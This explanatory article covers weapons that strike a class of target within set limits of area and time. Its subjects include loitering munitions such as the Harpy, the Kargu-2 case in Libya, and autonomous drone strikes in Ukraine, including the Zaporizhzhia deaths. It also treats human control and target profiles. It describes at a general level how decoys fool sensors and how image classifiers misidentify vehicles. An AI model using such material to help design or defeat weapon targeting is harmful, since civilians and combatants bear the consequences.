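# Weapons launched at a class of target within set limits of area and time

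## Launching a weapon at a category of target

Some weapons attack a kind of object, such as enemy radars or tanks, rather than a specific object that a person chose beforehand. The person who launches such a weapon sets the kind of object, the area and the length of time. Within those limits, the weapon's sensors and software determine which object it strikes and when. The best-known examples are loitering munitions, explosive drones that fly over an area searching or waiting for a target, then destroy themselves by diving into it. A loitering munition that needs no approval after launch is a standard example of an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments disagree about the exact definition.

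### One launch, step by step

The Harpy, an anti-radar munition that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing in the 1980s, is the simplest example of the sequence. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes how it works, based mostly on the manufacturer's material and press reports.

Before launch, the crew marks a loitering area on the map and specifies the radio frequencies that will count as signs of an enemy radar. The crew has some reason to think that air-defence radars are in that area, but it need not know where they are, how many there are, or whether anyone will switch them on. IAI advertises that the Harpy "can be launched without prior intelligence on the target's location".

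The crew fires the munition from a canister on a truck. In the fully autonomous mode, this is the crew's last decision. They have decided that it is worth destroying radars of a certain kind in this area over the next few hours, and have accepted in advance that the munition will attack whichever of them it finds.

The munition flies itself to the area and circles. Its seeker detects radar emissions and compares their frequencies with the specified ones. The munition does not attack while every radar in the area is off.

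When a radar switches on and its signal matches the target profile, the munition turns towards it and dives. The match determines which radar the munition hits and when, neither of which the crew chose. The enemy partly determines this too, because the radar's operators chose when to transmit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a core problem with autonomous weapons in general. The environment triggers the strike, so the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target, the timing or the exact place.

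If the radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy breaks off and returns to circling. The next matching signal may come from a different radar. A later version, the Harpy NG, can also be programmed to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if it cannot locate its target.

It is less clear how armies have used the Harpy than what it can do. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls the munition "fully autonomous" and advertises "unmatched mission success in combat", but describes no particular strike. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it remains unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

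### Launches at a target the crew has chosen

A crew that can see one tank aims a guided missile at it, waits for the missile's seeker to lock on, and fires. The missile may well be a "fire and forget" weapon, which means that nobody can recall or redirect it after launch. The same is true of the Harpy, and IAI's brochure uses the same phrase for it. The difference is that the missile crew knew which tank it was attacking when it fired, so the missile's electronics only had to steer.

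The contrast is less sharp for missiles that lock on after launch. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot who fires at aircraft too far away to see, relying on radar data and an understanding of the overall situation. The missile carries no data about the particular aircraft; it flies to a point, turns on its seeker and homes in on something that fits its parameters. The pilot still chooses the target, by timing and aiming the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view when it turns on.

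A guided missile, too, may recognise nothing finer than a class of object. Scharre and Horowitz write that the sensor and algorithm in a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those in a guided missile. The loitering munition stays up longer and covers more ground. Their example of a guided missile is the American HARM, which homes in on radars, as the Harpy loitering munition does. At top speed the HARM covers its maximum range in about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only if the crew fires it at a radar they already know about. A Harpy flies for hours. Whether a crew has chosen a particular radar or only the category "radar" can therefore depend on the weapon's fuel and speed.

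In an intermediate case, the crew chooses a specific target group, such as a tank column it has located. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the CBU-105 as an example. This air-dropped weapon releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each submunition can home in on a separate vehicle. The crew knows which column it is attacking but not which submunition will hit which tank. Under US policy, knowing the column is enough for the targets to count as selected by a person.

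Unlike the Harpy, some drones have an operator who approves the strike on video. IAI's Harop, for example, also flies itself to a holding area and waits there. But according to Watts and Bode, its operator then uses video from its camera to pick out a target, orders the attack, and can still call it off. The operator may know as little at launch as the Harpy's crew does, but sees the object before approving an attack on it.

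Bode and Watts surveyed 24 models of loitering munition and found that most resemble the Harop in this respect, at least in their advertising. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) connects the practice with the number and variety of civilians and civilian objects on land, where uncertainty about the time and place of a strike matters more. However, IAI also sells a smaller munition with both cameras and a radar seeker, and offers "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation as an option, so the same drone can be used either way.

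### The engagement window

A crew that launches a weapon like the Harpy controls the strike mostly through the limits it sets beforehand. These limits, together called the engagement window, are the target class, the area, the period and sometimes a maximum number of strikes. The weapon may attack within these limits without further approval.

The target class is the kind of object that the weapon may attack. A Harpy crew thinks of the class as "enemy air-defence radars", but the weapon has only a target profile, the sensor pattern that stands in for the class, which in this case is a set of frequencies. Radars are a convenient class because they emit signals that the weapon can detect, but other classes are possible. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area, turns on its seeker and looks for Russian tanks using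 an algorithm trained on a dataset of such tanks.

The area is the region that the weapon may search, which soldiers often call a "kill box". Work calls munitions of this type "bounded search weapons". According to his account, the designers of the American versions limited the size of the search area and how long the weapon may search. They also gave it a library of approved targets, and it will not start an attack on anything outside that library.

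Fuel limits how long the period can be, and a commander can set a shorter one. What the weapon will do when the period ends must also be decided before launch. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, as Work quotes it, requires a weapon to finish its engagements in a time frame "consistent with commander and operator intentions" or, if it can't, to stop or seek further input from an operator. The Harpy NG, for example, can stop by ditching in a designated area.

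A munition that destroys itself can strike only once, but the number of strikes matters when a crew launches twelve of them into the same area, or when the weapon can fire and fly on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, wants new rules to limit the "scale" of operation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* lists scale alongside the type of target, the duration and the geographic scope, which closely matches the four parts of the window.

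The window limits what the weapon may do, but it does not determine who else is in the area or whether anyone is watching. A crew can set a small window around a crowded place or a large one over empty sea. Boulanin and colleagues treat measures that shape the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out for the duration of the operation, as a separate kind of control. They treat arrangements for a person to supervise the weapon and intervene as another.

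### In, on and out of the loop

People usually discuss human control of weapons using three labels. The wording that became common comes from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. A weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command", on the loop if it can do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions", and out of the loop if it can do so "without any human input or interaction". The report also classes a supervised weapon as out-of-the-loop if the supervision is limited enough.

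The labels spread quickly. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched them to the terms in the US directive, and *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), included a separate box on the typology.

The Harpy launch fits none of the three categories neatly. The human command to launch did not specify a radar, so the human was not clearly in the loop, even though the Harpy would not have attacked any radar without that command. A human on the loop must be watching and able to intervene, which the fully autonomous mode does not require. "Out of the loop" does not fit literally either, because the crew supplied the frequencies, the area, and the judgment that radars there were worth attacking. The 2012 report was mainly concerned with future machines, and it stated that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although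 the Harpy was already in service.

Scharre and Horowitz removed the ambiguity by basing their three categories on whether a human is in, on or out of the loop for selecting and engaging *specific targets*. By that definition, the human is out of the loop with the Harpy, which in 2015 was the only operational loitering munition that they could find. A human is in the loop with the tank crew's missile, even though nobody can call it back. The rule is clear and useful, but it assumes that the decision that matters is the choice of the particular object. Someone who thinks the decision that matters is whether to attack at all will count the person who launches the weapon as in the loop.

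The labels also matter more in public argument than in some of the rules. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and analysts often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Work also finds no such requirement in the directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify when in the sequence a person must exercise that judgment.

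### Two questions

The first question is whether the decision to launch counts as human control of the strike that follows. Work argues that it does, provided that a person deliberately decided on a lawful attack and the strike follows directly from that decision. Boulanin and colleagues are more worried. They argue that autonomy puts distance "in time, space and understanding" between a person's decision to use force and its consequences, and that limits on the weapon's use can reduce the resulting unpredictability, or at least compensate for it. The two positions overlap, however. Work also wants the weapon to stay within authorised bounds of space and time, and Boulanin and colleagues do not ask for a person to approve every strike in every circumstance.

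The second question, how wide the window of area and time may grow before the launch decision no longer counts as human control, is therefore the harder one to avoid. A crew that draws the area tightly around one radar whose position it knows, and sets the period to five minutes, has all but chosen that radar, much as a HARM crew would. If the crew instead sets the area to a whole province and the period to a day, it has given the same order, to attack enemy radars, but it knows almost nothing about any particular strike that may result. The seeker and the software could be identical in the two cases. If only the first launch counts as human control, the difference has to lie in the window or in what the crew knows about the world inside it.

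Governments debate these weapons under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what an attacker may strike. Their standing forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 have done so through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

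The latest CCW conference ended in Geneva in November 2026. The treaty's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), but they did agree to keep looking for some form of international agreement. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most parties wanted a binding agreement, while countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

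## Weapons built to search an area and strike on their own

Some artillery shells search for their own targets, but only for a few seconds and over an area the size of four or five football pitches. Two examples are BONUS, made jointly by BAE Systems in Sweden and Nexter in France, and the German SMArt 155. A gun crew fires the shell towards a place where it expects armoured vehicles. The shell releases two submunitions above that place, which spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground. If the heat and outline of an object match the target profile, the submunition fires a slug of metal down through the vehicle's roof. A submunition that finds no match destroys itself.

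BAE advertises a search area of up to 32,000 square metres for each BONUS submunition, a circle about 200 metres across. Nobody can call the shell back after firing, but, as with the CBU-105, the crew normally fires at a specific target group, such as a column a scout or drone has just reported. The shell arrives within a minute or two, so the situation has little time to change.

Brimstone is a British air-launched missile for use against armour. The original version has a radar seeker that can search for vehicles by itself after launch. The crew can limit the search to a set area, so that the missile can pass over friendly troops without attacking their vehicles, and the missile destroys itself if it finds nothing in that area. The Royal Air Force could not use this mode in Afghanistan, where its rules of engagement required a person to control the attack. The manufacturer, MBDA, then added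 a laser seeker that lets someone mark a particular vehicle. The later missile has both modes, so knowing that a strike used one is not enough to tell whether a person chose the vehicle it hit.

### A missile and a mine at sea

The US Navy's anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, could reach ships roughly 460 kilometres away. At the speed of an airliner, the flight took about half an hour, in which a warship making 30 knots could move almost 30 kilometres in any direction. Even if the crew knew exactly where the ship was at launch, the missile might have to find it within a circle of 2,600 square kilometres, about 80,000 times the area that one BONUS submunition covers. The missile flew a search pattern across the area with its radar on and attacked a ship that fitted its target profile.

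The crew usually had a particular ship or group of ships in mind, but the missile had limited means of telling that ship from others nearby. The Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the early 1990s. The usual explanation is that officers could not be confident the missile would find the intended warship rather than a merchant vessel or empty sea, and that the Soviet fleet that had justified it was no longer much of a threat. The Navy has since developed a new anti-ship Tomahawk with a datalink that lets a crew send it new information in flight.

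CAPTOR, an American naval mine of the same period, covered a small area for a very long time. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. Its sensors listened for submarines and disregarded surface ships, and the capsule released the torpedo when the sound matched a submarine's. Open sources usually give a listening range of about a kilometre and a working life of weeks to months. The people who laid the mine therefore knew to within about a kilometre where the attack would start, but almost nothing about which submarine would set it off or in which month.

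### The Harpy and its relatives

IAI gives the Harpy a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours, according to the catalogue by Watts and Bode. The range limits how far away the loitering area can be, but the endurance has more effect on how long after launch the weapon can strike. A radar crew that stays silent all morning can still be attacked if it switches its radar on in the afternoon, by which time what the launching crew knew about the area is out of date.

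Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy besides Israel. They also note that IAI developed a datalink for the Harpy so that a person could designate targets remotely, so operators may be able to intervene with some Harpys after launch. The Harop has such a link as standard, and its operator approves each strike on video.

One defence publication called Taiwan's Chien Hsiang a near-copy of the Harpy, but officials at the state institute that makes it say the resemblance is coincidental. Press reports in the catalogue give it a range of 1,000 kilometres and five hours in the air, and one trailer can carry up to twelve. According to the institute's officials, a Chien Hsiang that loses the signal of its designated radar can loiter for more than 500 kilometres of flight in case the signal comes back. Analysts think it could attack without a person in the loop,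 but none has shown that Taiwan intends to use it that way.

The table compares these weapons with the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that became famous for an episode in Libya. An asterisk marks a figure based on the manufacturer's claim. The figures for the Tomahawk and CAPTOR are approximate and come from open sources.

| Weapon | Target class | Area | Time searching | Strikes | Can anyone intervene after launch? |
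|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS | Armoured vehicles | Up to 32,000 m² per submunition* | Seconds | 2 | No |
| SMArt 155 | Armoured vehicles | Similar in scale to BONUS | Seconds | 2 | No |
| Brimstone, radar mode | Armoured vehicles | Set by the crew before launch | A few minutes at most | 1 | No |
| CAPTOR | Submarines | About 1 km around the mine | Weeks to months | 1 | No |
| Kargu-2 | People, light vehicles, parked aircraft and other objects | Up to 10 km from launch* | Up to 30 minutes* | 1 | Yes, according to the maker; disputed for Libya |
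| Tomahawk, anti-ship version | Warships | A patch of sea up to about 460 km away | Minutes, after a flight of up to half an hour | 1 | No |
| Harpy | Air-defence radars | A loitering area within 200 km* | Up to 9 hours, including the flight out* | 1 | Not in the autonomous mode |
| Harop | Radars and other objects that the operator picks out | A loitering area set before launch | Several hours* | 1 | Yes, by video link |
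| Chien Hsiang | Air-defence radars | Range of 1,000 km, from press reports | Up to 5 hours, from press reports | 1 | Unclear |

The table lists the search area that the designers fixed for BONUS, but the figures for the Harpy and the Chien Hsiang are outer limits, and the crew may set much smaller ones.

### Programmes that ended early

LOCAAS would have been an American counterpart to the Harpy for use against vehicles. Lockheed Martin developed it for the US Air Force from the 1990s as a small winged munition that would fly over an area, recognise military vehicles with a laser-based sensor and choose among them. The programme ended in the mid-2000s without producing a weapon for service. Accounts of its end mention both money and unease in the Air Force about attacking ground targets without human approval, but do not show which mattered more.

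Such cancellations may not reflect a problem with autonomy, since armies drop many weapons for other reasons. Three of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied never entered service. The developer's work on the British Fire Shadow was cancelled, and the American Battlehawk and the South Korean Devil Killer apparently attracted too few orders. The anti-ship Tomahawk is better evidence of a problem with wide windows, because doubts about what the missile would find at the end of its flight bore directly on whether officers would fire it.

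### The catalogue of 24 loitering munitions

Most loitering munitions are newer and much smaller than the Harpy. To find out how automated they are, Bode and Watts compiled information on models from ten countries that at least 16 states have acquired. They included eight Israeli and four American models because companies in those countries have led the field, and added models from newer producers such as Turkey, China and Poland. They also made sure to include models that had been used in combat. They left out the drones of non-state groups. They also left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly for lack of data and partly because it mostly flies to preloaded coordinates, so it is doubtful whether it loiters at all.

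The catalogue lists each model's range, endurance, sensors, warhead and target type, and whatever could be found about automated flight, automated attack and the operator's role. The information comes from manufacturers and defence ministries where possible, and otherwise from the defence press, older catalogues and social media posts. The 24 models were selected deliberately, so their proportions can't be read as shares of the world's stock.

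All 24 munitions have some form of automated navigation, which usually means the munition flies itself to an area while the operator monitors it from a ground station. Fewer have automated targeting. Bode and Watts found at least eight models whose makers or other sources describe software that recognises targets or objects, among them the Kargu-2, the Russian KUB-BLA and the American Switchblade 300 and 600. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

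Most makers advertise operator approval of attacks, and a majority of the models reportedly also let the operator abort an attack, for instance if a civilian walks into view. DefendTex, the Australian maker of the Drone40, has said that its munitions will never attack without a person's authorisation. By contrast, the chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", a remark Bode and Watts quote on the ICRC's blog. Bode and Watts call this a latent capability, meaning that the munition may be able to find and strike a target alone even though its operators are supposed to approve each attack.

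They also found that the target classes had widened. Early munitions, like the Harpy, attacked radars. Of the 24 models in the catalogue, only three are mainly for use against radars, eight against armour, and 13 against people and unarmoured vehicles. Makers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas. The munitions for use against people can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of five to 50 kilometres, so some approach the Harpy's endurance while searching for targets that are far harder to recognise than radars.

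The word "autonomous" does little to distinguish these products. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker a "fully autonomous" munition that can "locate, acquire and strike operator-designated targets". A munition that strikes a target its operator has designated is autonomous in roughly the sense that a guided missile is. The Polish Warmate's "fully autonomous attack mode" also applies to a target that someone has selected. Counting the products advertised as autonomous would therefore badly overestimate the number of weapons that choose their own targets.

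Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to buyers and then play it down when the United Nations looks into it. Even accurate technical details would not show whether the rules of engagement allow soldiers to use an automated mode. Bode and Watts therefore say they can't know whether armies use the capabilities in their list. In 2023 they tentatively concluded that armies did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons.

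### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Two years earlier, a UN report had seemed to describe such a use. The report, by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya, covered the civil war between the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord and forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. One paragraph in its more than 500 pages described a March 2020 attack on Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters. The panel classed the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, as a lethal autonomous weapon system. It wrote that these systems had been programmed so that they could attack without a data link to their operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

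In the paragraph that Bode and Watts reproduce, the panel did not go as far as news outlets around the world, which reported this as the first time a drone had hunted down people on its own. The panel attributed the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 "and other loitering munitions", so it is unclear which machine hit which target. It mentioned significant casualties in the battle but did not say outright that any Kargu-2 strike injured or killed someone. Nor did it explicitly say whether the Kargu-2s were in autonomous or manual mode, and they may have had a data connection even if they didn't need one.

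STM's statements changed around this time. In a 2018 video, the company advertised autonomous and manual modes and said the drone could "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". Flying to coordinates doesn't involve searching for a class of target, but the same video appeared to show the software detecting a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then struck. After the UN report, STM wrote that the operator performs the whole strike and that the drone is autonomous only in navigation. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the company always thinks a human should be in the loop.

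Bode and Watts think that STM most likely changed its language rather than the technology, and the timing supports them. If they are right, the Kargu-2 could probably recognise some objects in 2020, and STM had a commercial reason to say so then and a reputational reason to stop later. The question about Libya, which the UN panel left open, remains unresolved. Answering it would require the drones' settings, their flight data or testimony from the people who launched them, none of which is public.

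If the drones did attack on their own, they did so within a smaller area and a shorter time than a Harpy would, since a Kargu-2 weighs seven kilograms and flies for half an hour. The target class would be the concern, because retreating fighters can surrender and a convoy can include civilian trucks.

### Drones that follow a target a person has chosen

The war in Ukraine has produced far more automated strikes, but most of the reported ones belong to a different category from the Harpy. An operator flies an explosive drone by video, sees a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the vehicle in the video and steers the drone into it. The drone can keep steering toward the vehicle even if jamming cuts the radio link during the approach. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as the only large-scale use of machine vision up to the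 summer of 2026.

Such a drone attacks a particular object that a person chose. It has no engagement window, even if it loses its link. The operator is in much the same position as a soldier who locks a missile onto a tank and fires.

This handover now happens farther from the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that target recognition works at an average range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. It also reports that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Gains of that size would give armies a strong reason to automate even if nobody wanted machines to choose targets.

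However, longer range weakens the operator's role. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Мартищенко quotes a Ukrainian who describes AI that detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the operator may not see it. A person who confirms the square still chooses a particular object, but largely because the software pointed it out. Removing the confirmation would require only a small technical change.

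Several accounts from the winter of 2025–26 do not clearly separate drones that search for a target from drones that follow one already chosen. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) describes drones that target and attack without human intervention "at the final stage". Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) describes drones that "fly, hunt, and strike with little human control", sometimes completing the last seconds of an attack alone. "Hunt" suggests a drone that searches, while completing only the last seconds suggests one that follows a chosen target. Both summaries draw on New York Times reporting that covered a range of products, so they probably describe different drones. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) stated that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed to the battlefield", with Ukraine as its example. Drones that only finish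 an attack are poor evidence for that claim, though it may well be right.

Ukraine and Russia were both trying to make their weapons more autonomous. *Ukranian Drones* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, as saying that the government was trying to "stimulate development of every stage of autonomy". It also reports that Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, examined downed Russian drones and found that Russia was adopting AI-enhanced weapons. Progress might be slow because, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, drones with more capable AI need new algorithms, a great deal of computing power and data, and long testing.

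### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented case of a drone that chose its own final target is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, about six small winged Molniya drones flew at a petrol station there. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), one hit a wall on the way, and its wreckage killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

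Ukrainian investigators think an operator programmed the drone before launch to fly to a particular site. They think the drone stayed on course by comparing its camera view with stored images of the terrain, and that near the site its software looked for an object it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steered towards it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) likewise reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific location.

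If that is correct, the drones operated within narrow limits. They searched one petrol station and its surroundings, only at the end of a short flight, and each could strike once. A person had decided to attack the site, and the drone selected which object there to hit. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) is a fair headline in that nobody could intervene after launch, but it could mislead a reader into imagining a drone that roamed the city and picked out a petrol station for itself.

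The evidence supporting the investigators' account varies in strength. The drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none in the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was flying them, but the same would be true of drones flying to fixed coordinates. They also carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at CSIS, called the chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. Nvidia replied that they have many uses, and Ruberry notes that although the company doesn't sell them in Russia, they are available through resale markets. The minicomputers could have been there only to match terrain images.

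The most important evidence is the drone's unencrypted software, which Ukrainian experts say showed the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone that flies to coordinates does not need a list of target types, and neither does one that only tracks what an operator marks, at least if it cannot receive the mark. Together with the missing antennas, the code is strong evidence that the drone selects targets by class.

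The public knows the code only from the Ukrainian side's description. Journalists saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Meduza's summary says the data came from the minicomputer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tu.no's says it came from chips in drones that had failed to explode. It is reasonable to infer that the fatal drone ran the same software, given its type and the group it flew in. Because it hit a wall, its impact point doesn't show what, if anything, it had recognised by then.

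### Ukraine's own tests

The public evidence that Ukraine has tested similar weapons is weaker. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, an interview from July 2026, Fedorov described a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said that Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Fedorov had good access to the facts as defence minister, a post he had just lost, but he also named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. He did not give the drone's target class, search area or time limit, so it's impossible to place the weapon in the table above.

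An earlier test may have killed soldiers. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that drones had found and struck targets by themselves after launch, in a trial about two years before the magazine's report. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), a June 2026 summary of that report, says only that the drones "may" have killed people. The claim depends on Kokhanovskyi's word, but if it is true, the first such deaths in this war came in about 2024, before the Zaporizhzhia strike and on the other side.

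For most strikes, outsiders can't tell a drone that follows a chosen target from one that searches for a class of target. Both can carry a camera and a small computer, both can hit a vehicle after losing the radio link, and both look the same in video of the last few seconds. A missing antenna rules out an operator who marks the target in flight, but not a person who chose a fixed object before launch. Ukraine had found wreckage with a camera, a minicomputer and no antenna before 6 July, and officials say that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Only the drones' software and mission settings could show how many of them were searching for a class of target.

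## How a target class is described to a machine

A weapon's target profile never exactly matches the class of target its crew has in mind. A commander who orders an attack on "enemy air-defence radars" considers whose radars they are, what they are for, and whether they still matter to the battle. The Harpy's target profile is a list of radar frequencies, which contains none of this information.

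Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019), written for the British organisation Article 36, attributes the mismatch to how such weapons work. With a gun or an ordinary bomb, a person directs force at a "where and when", the place and time at which they believe the target will be present. Weapons that use a target profile apply force to a "what", striking wherever and whenever their sensor data meet the profile's conditions.

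A target profile can only use what the sensor measures. A pressure mine meant for enemy soldiers may go off under anything that presses down with more than 10 kilograms, which includes children, cattle and cars. An anti-vehicle mine set to go off at 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things are that heavy.

A profile can miss some members of the class, such as a radar that is switched off or a tank under netting, so the weapon doesn't attack them. The consequences of that error are mostly military. A profile can also match something outside the class, and civilians may be harmed as a result. With a given sensor, designers usually can't reduce one error without increasing the other. Some profiles fit the intended class closely, though. Moyes gives the example of a weapon programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match.

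Moyes also imagines a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. If civilian and military vehicles share the road, the weapon may hit either, and more civilian traffic makes a single strike less likely to hit a military vehicle. Moyes argues that the commander could not excuse the result by claiming not to know what fitted the profile. Testers therefore have to try the weapon on things it should not attack, because a trial using only armoured vehicles would show how often the weapon misses them but not what else it would hit.

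### Radar emissions

A radar profile is fairly easy to write down. A seeker can compare a signal's frequency, the length and spacing of its pulses, and the rhythm of the beam's sweeps with the profile. Military surveillance radars share parts of the spectrum with air-traffic, weather and ships' navigation radars, so a profile that gives only a broad frequency band could match some of those too. Adding more features excludes most of these false matches. But no feature of the signal shows who owns the radar. Because countries export radars, an army's enemy may use the same model as a neutral neighbour or the army itself.

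The enemy can avoid a match by switching the radar off or changing its signal, or can create a false match by transmitting an imitation from somewhere else. Kolesnikov's *Без права на ошибку* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes a Russian drone operator's screen with several apparent targets, only two of them real. The others are heat traps, a plywood and tarpaulin dummy, and false emitters. The newspaper has an obvious interest in praising operators who see through these tricks, but the tricks are simple and plausible. A weapon that checks only for the signal would not detect visible signs of a decoy, such as plywood.

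Reflected radar signals are also cheap to copy. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes Russian decoy drones made of foam or wood that carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly. On an air-defence radar, they look enough like an armed Shahed for the defenders to treat them as a threat. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. The defender wastes a missile on the false match, whether or not any civilians are nearby.

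Maurin runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial reason to think they matter, but he calls their effect on automated classifiers a proposal, not an observed result. He expects a decoy to work best when it is new, because engineers can train a system to recognise a fake once they have confirmed examples.

The crew that launches an anti-radar munition can understand its target profile but can't tell from the profile alone which transmitters in the area will fit it. To know that, the crew needs a recent survey of who is transmitting there, and anyone could switch on another radar after the survey ends.

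### The heat and outline of an armoured vehicle

Shells such as BONUS and SMArt 155 look for an object with roughly the temperature and outline of an armoured vehicle. A bulldozer, a bus or a large tractor might match, depending on how tightly the designers have set the limits. A tank wrecked by an earlier strike might also match if it is still hot. A working tank may fail to match if its engine has been off all night, or if the crew has changed its outline by welding a cage over the turret.

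The profile also doesn't specify which side a target belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and neither heat nor shape shows which army a tank belongs to. A gun crew firing at a column can rely on a scout who has just identified it, but a crew sending a munition to search a wide area needs the munition to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, unless the crew knows where its own tanks are.

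To exploit this kind of profile, an enemy needs a dummy of about the right size with a heater inside. The dummy takes more work than a heat source alone because it has to imitate two features in the same place, but a plywood tank is still far cheaper than a real one.

Engineers can learn a lot about what the profile actually covers by putting other vehicles under the sensor and recording which ones trigger it. The user has to rely on someone to have run these tests and included the vehicles that people drive in the area of the attack.

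How distinctive a target class is may matter more than how good the sensor is. The ICRC contrasts a profile of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with a profile of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape, and a sharper camera could not tell the two groups of trucks apart by shape.

### Learned image recognition

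A learned image classifier gets its profile from examples, without anyone writing it down. Engineers give a neural network many labelled images and adjust it until it produces the right labels. Any feature that separates the classes in those images can become part of the profile, even if nobody intended it to. Moyes pointed out in 2019 that this makes false matches hard to foresee, since an object that triggers one may look nothing like the target to a person.

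Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how large the unintended part can be. The networks classified vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which show the ground at night and through cloud. The standard test is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles. Shaya's network scored 99.1%. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), recent methods score so high on the standard tests that little room for improvement remains.

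Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of background 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set with 40 models of civilian vehicle, accuracy with the vehicle removed was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing.

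That result shows that the background contains enough clues to identify the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image uses them. A second experiment is better evidence that it does. Shaya trained networks on radar images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on the same vehicle models at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. When Shaya blanked out everything except the vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore been misleading the networks, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

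Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training images was 15 degrees from the test angle, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. This is a difficulty for a munition that may approach its target from any direction and height, although its maker can collect images from more angles.

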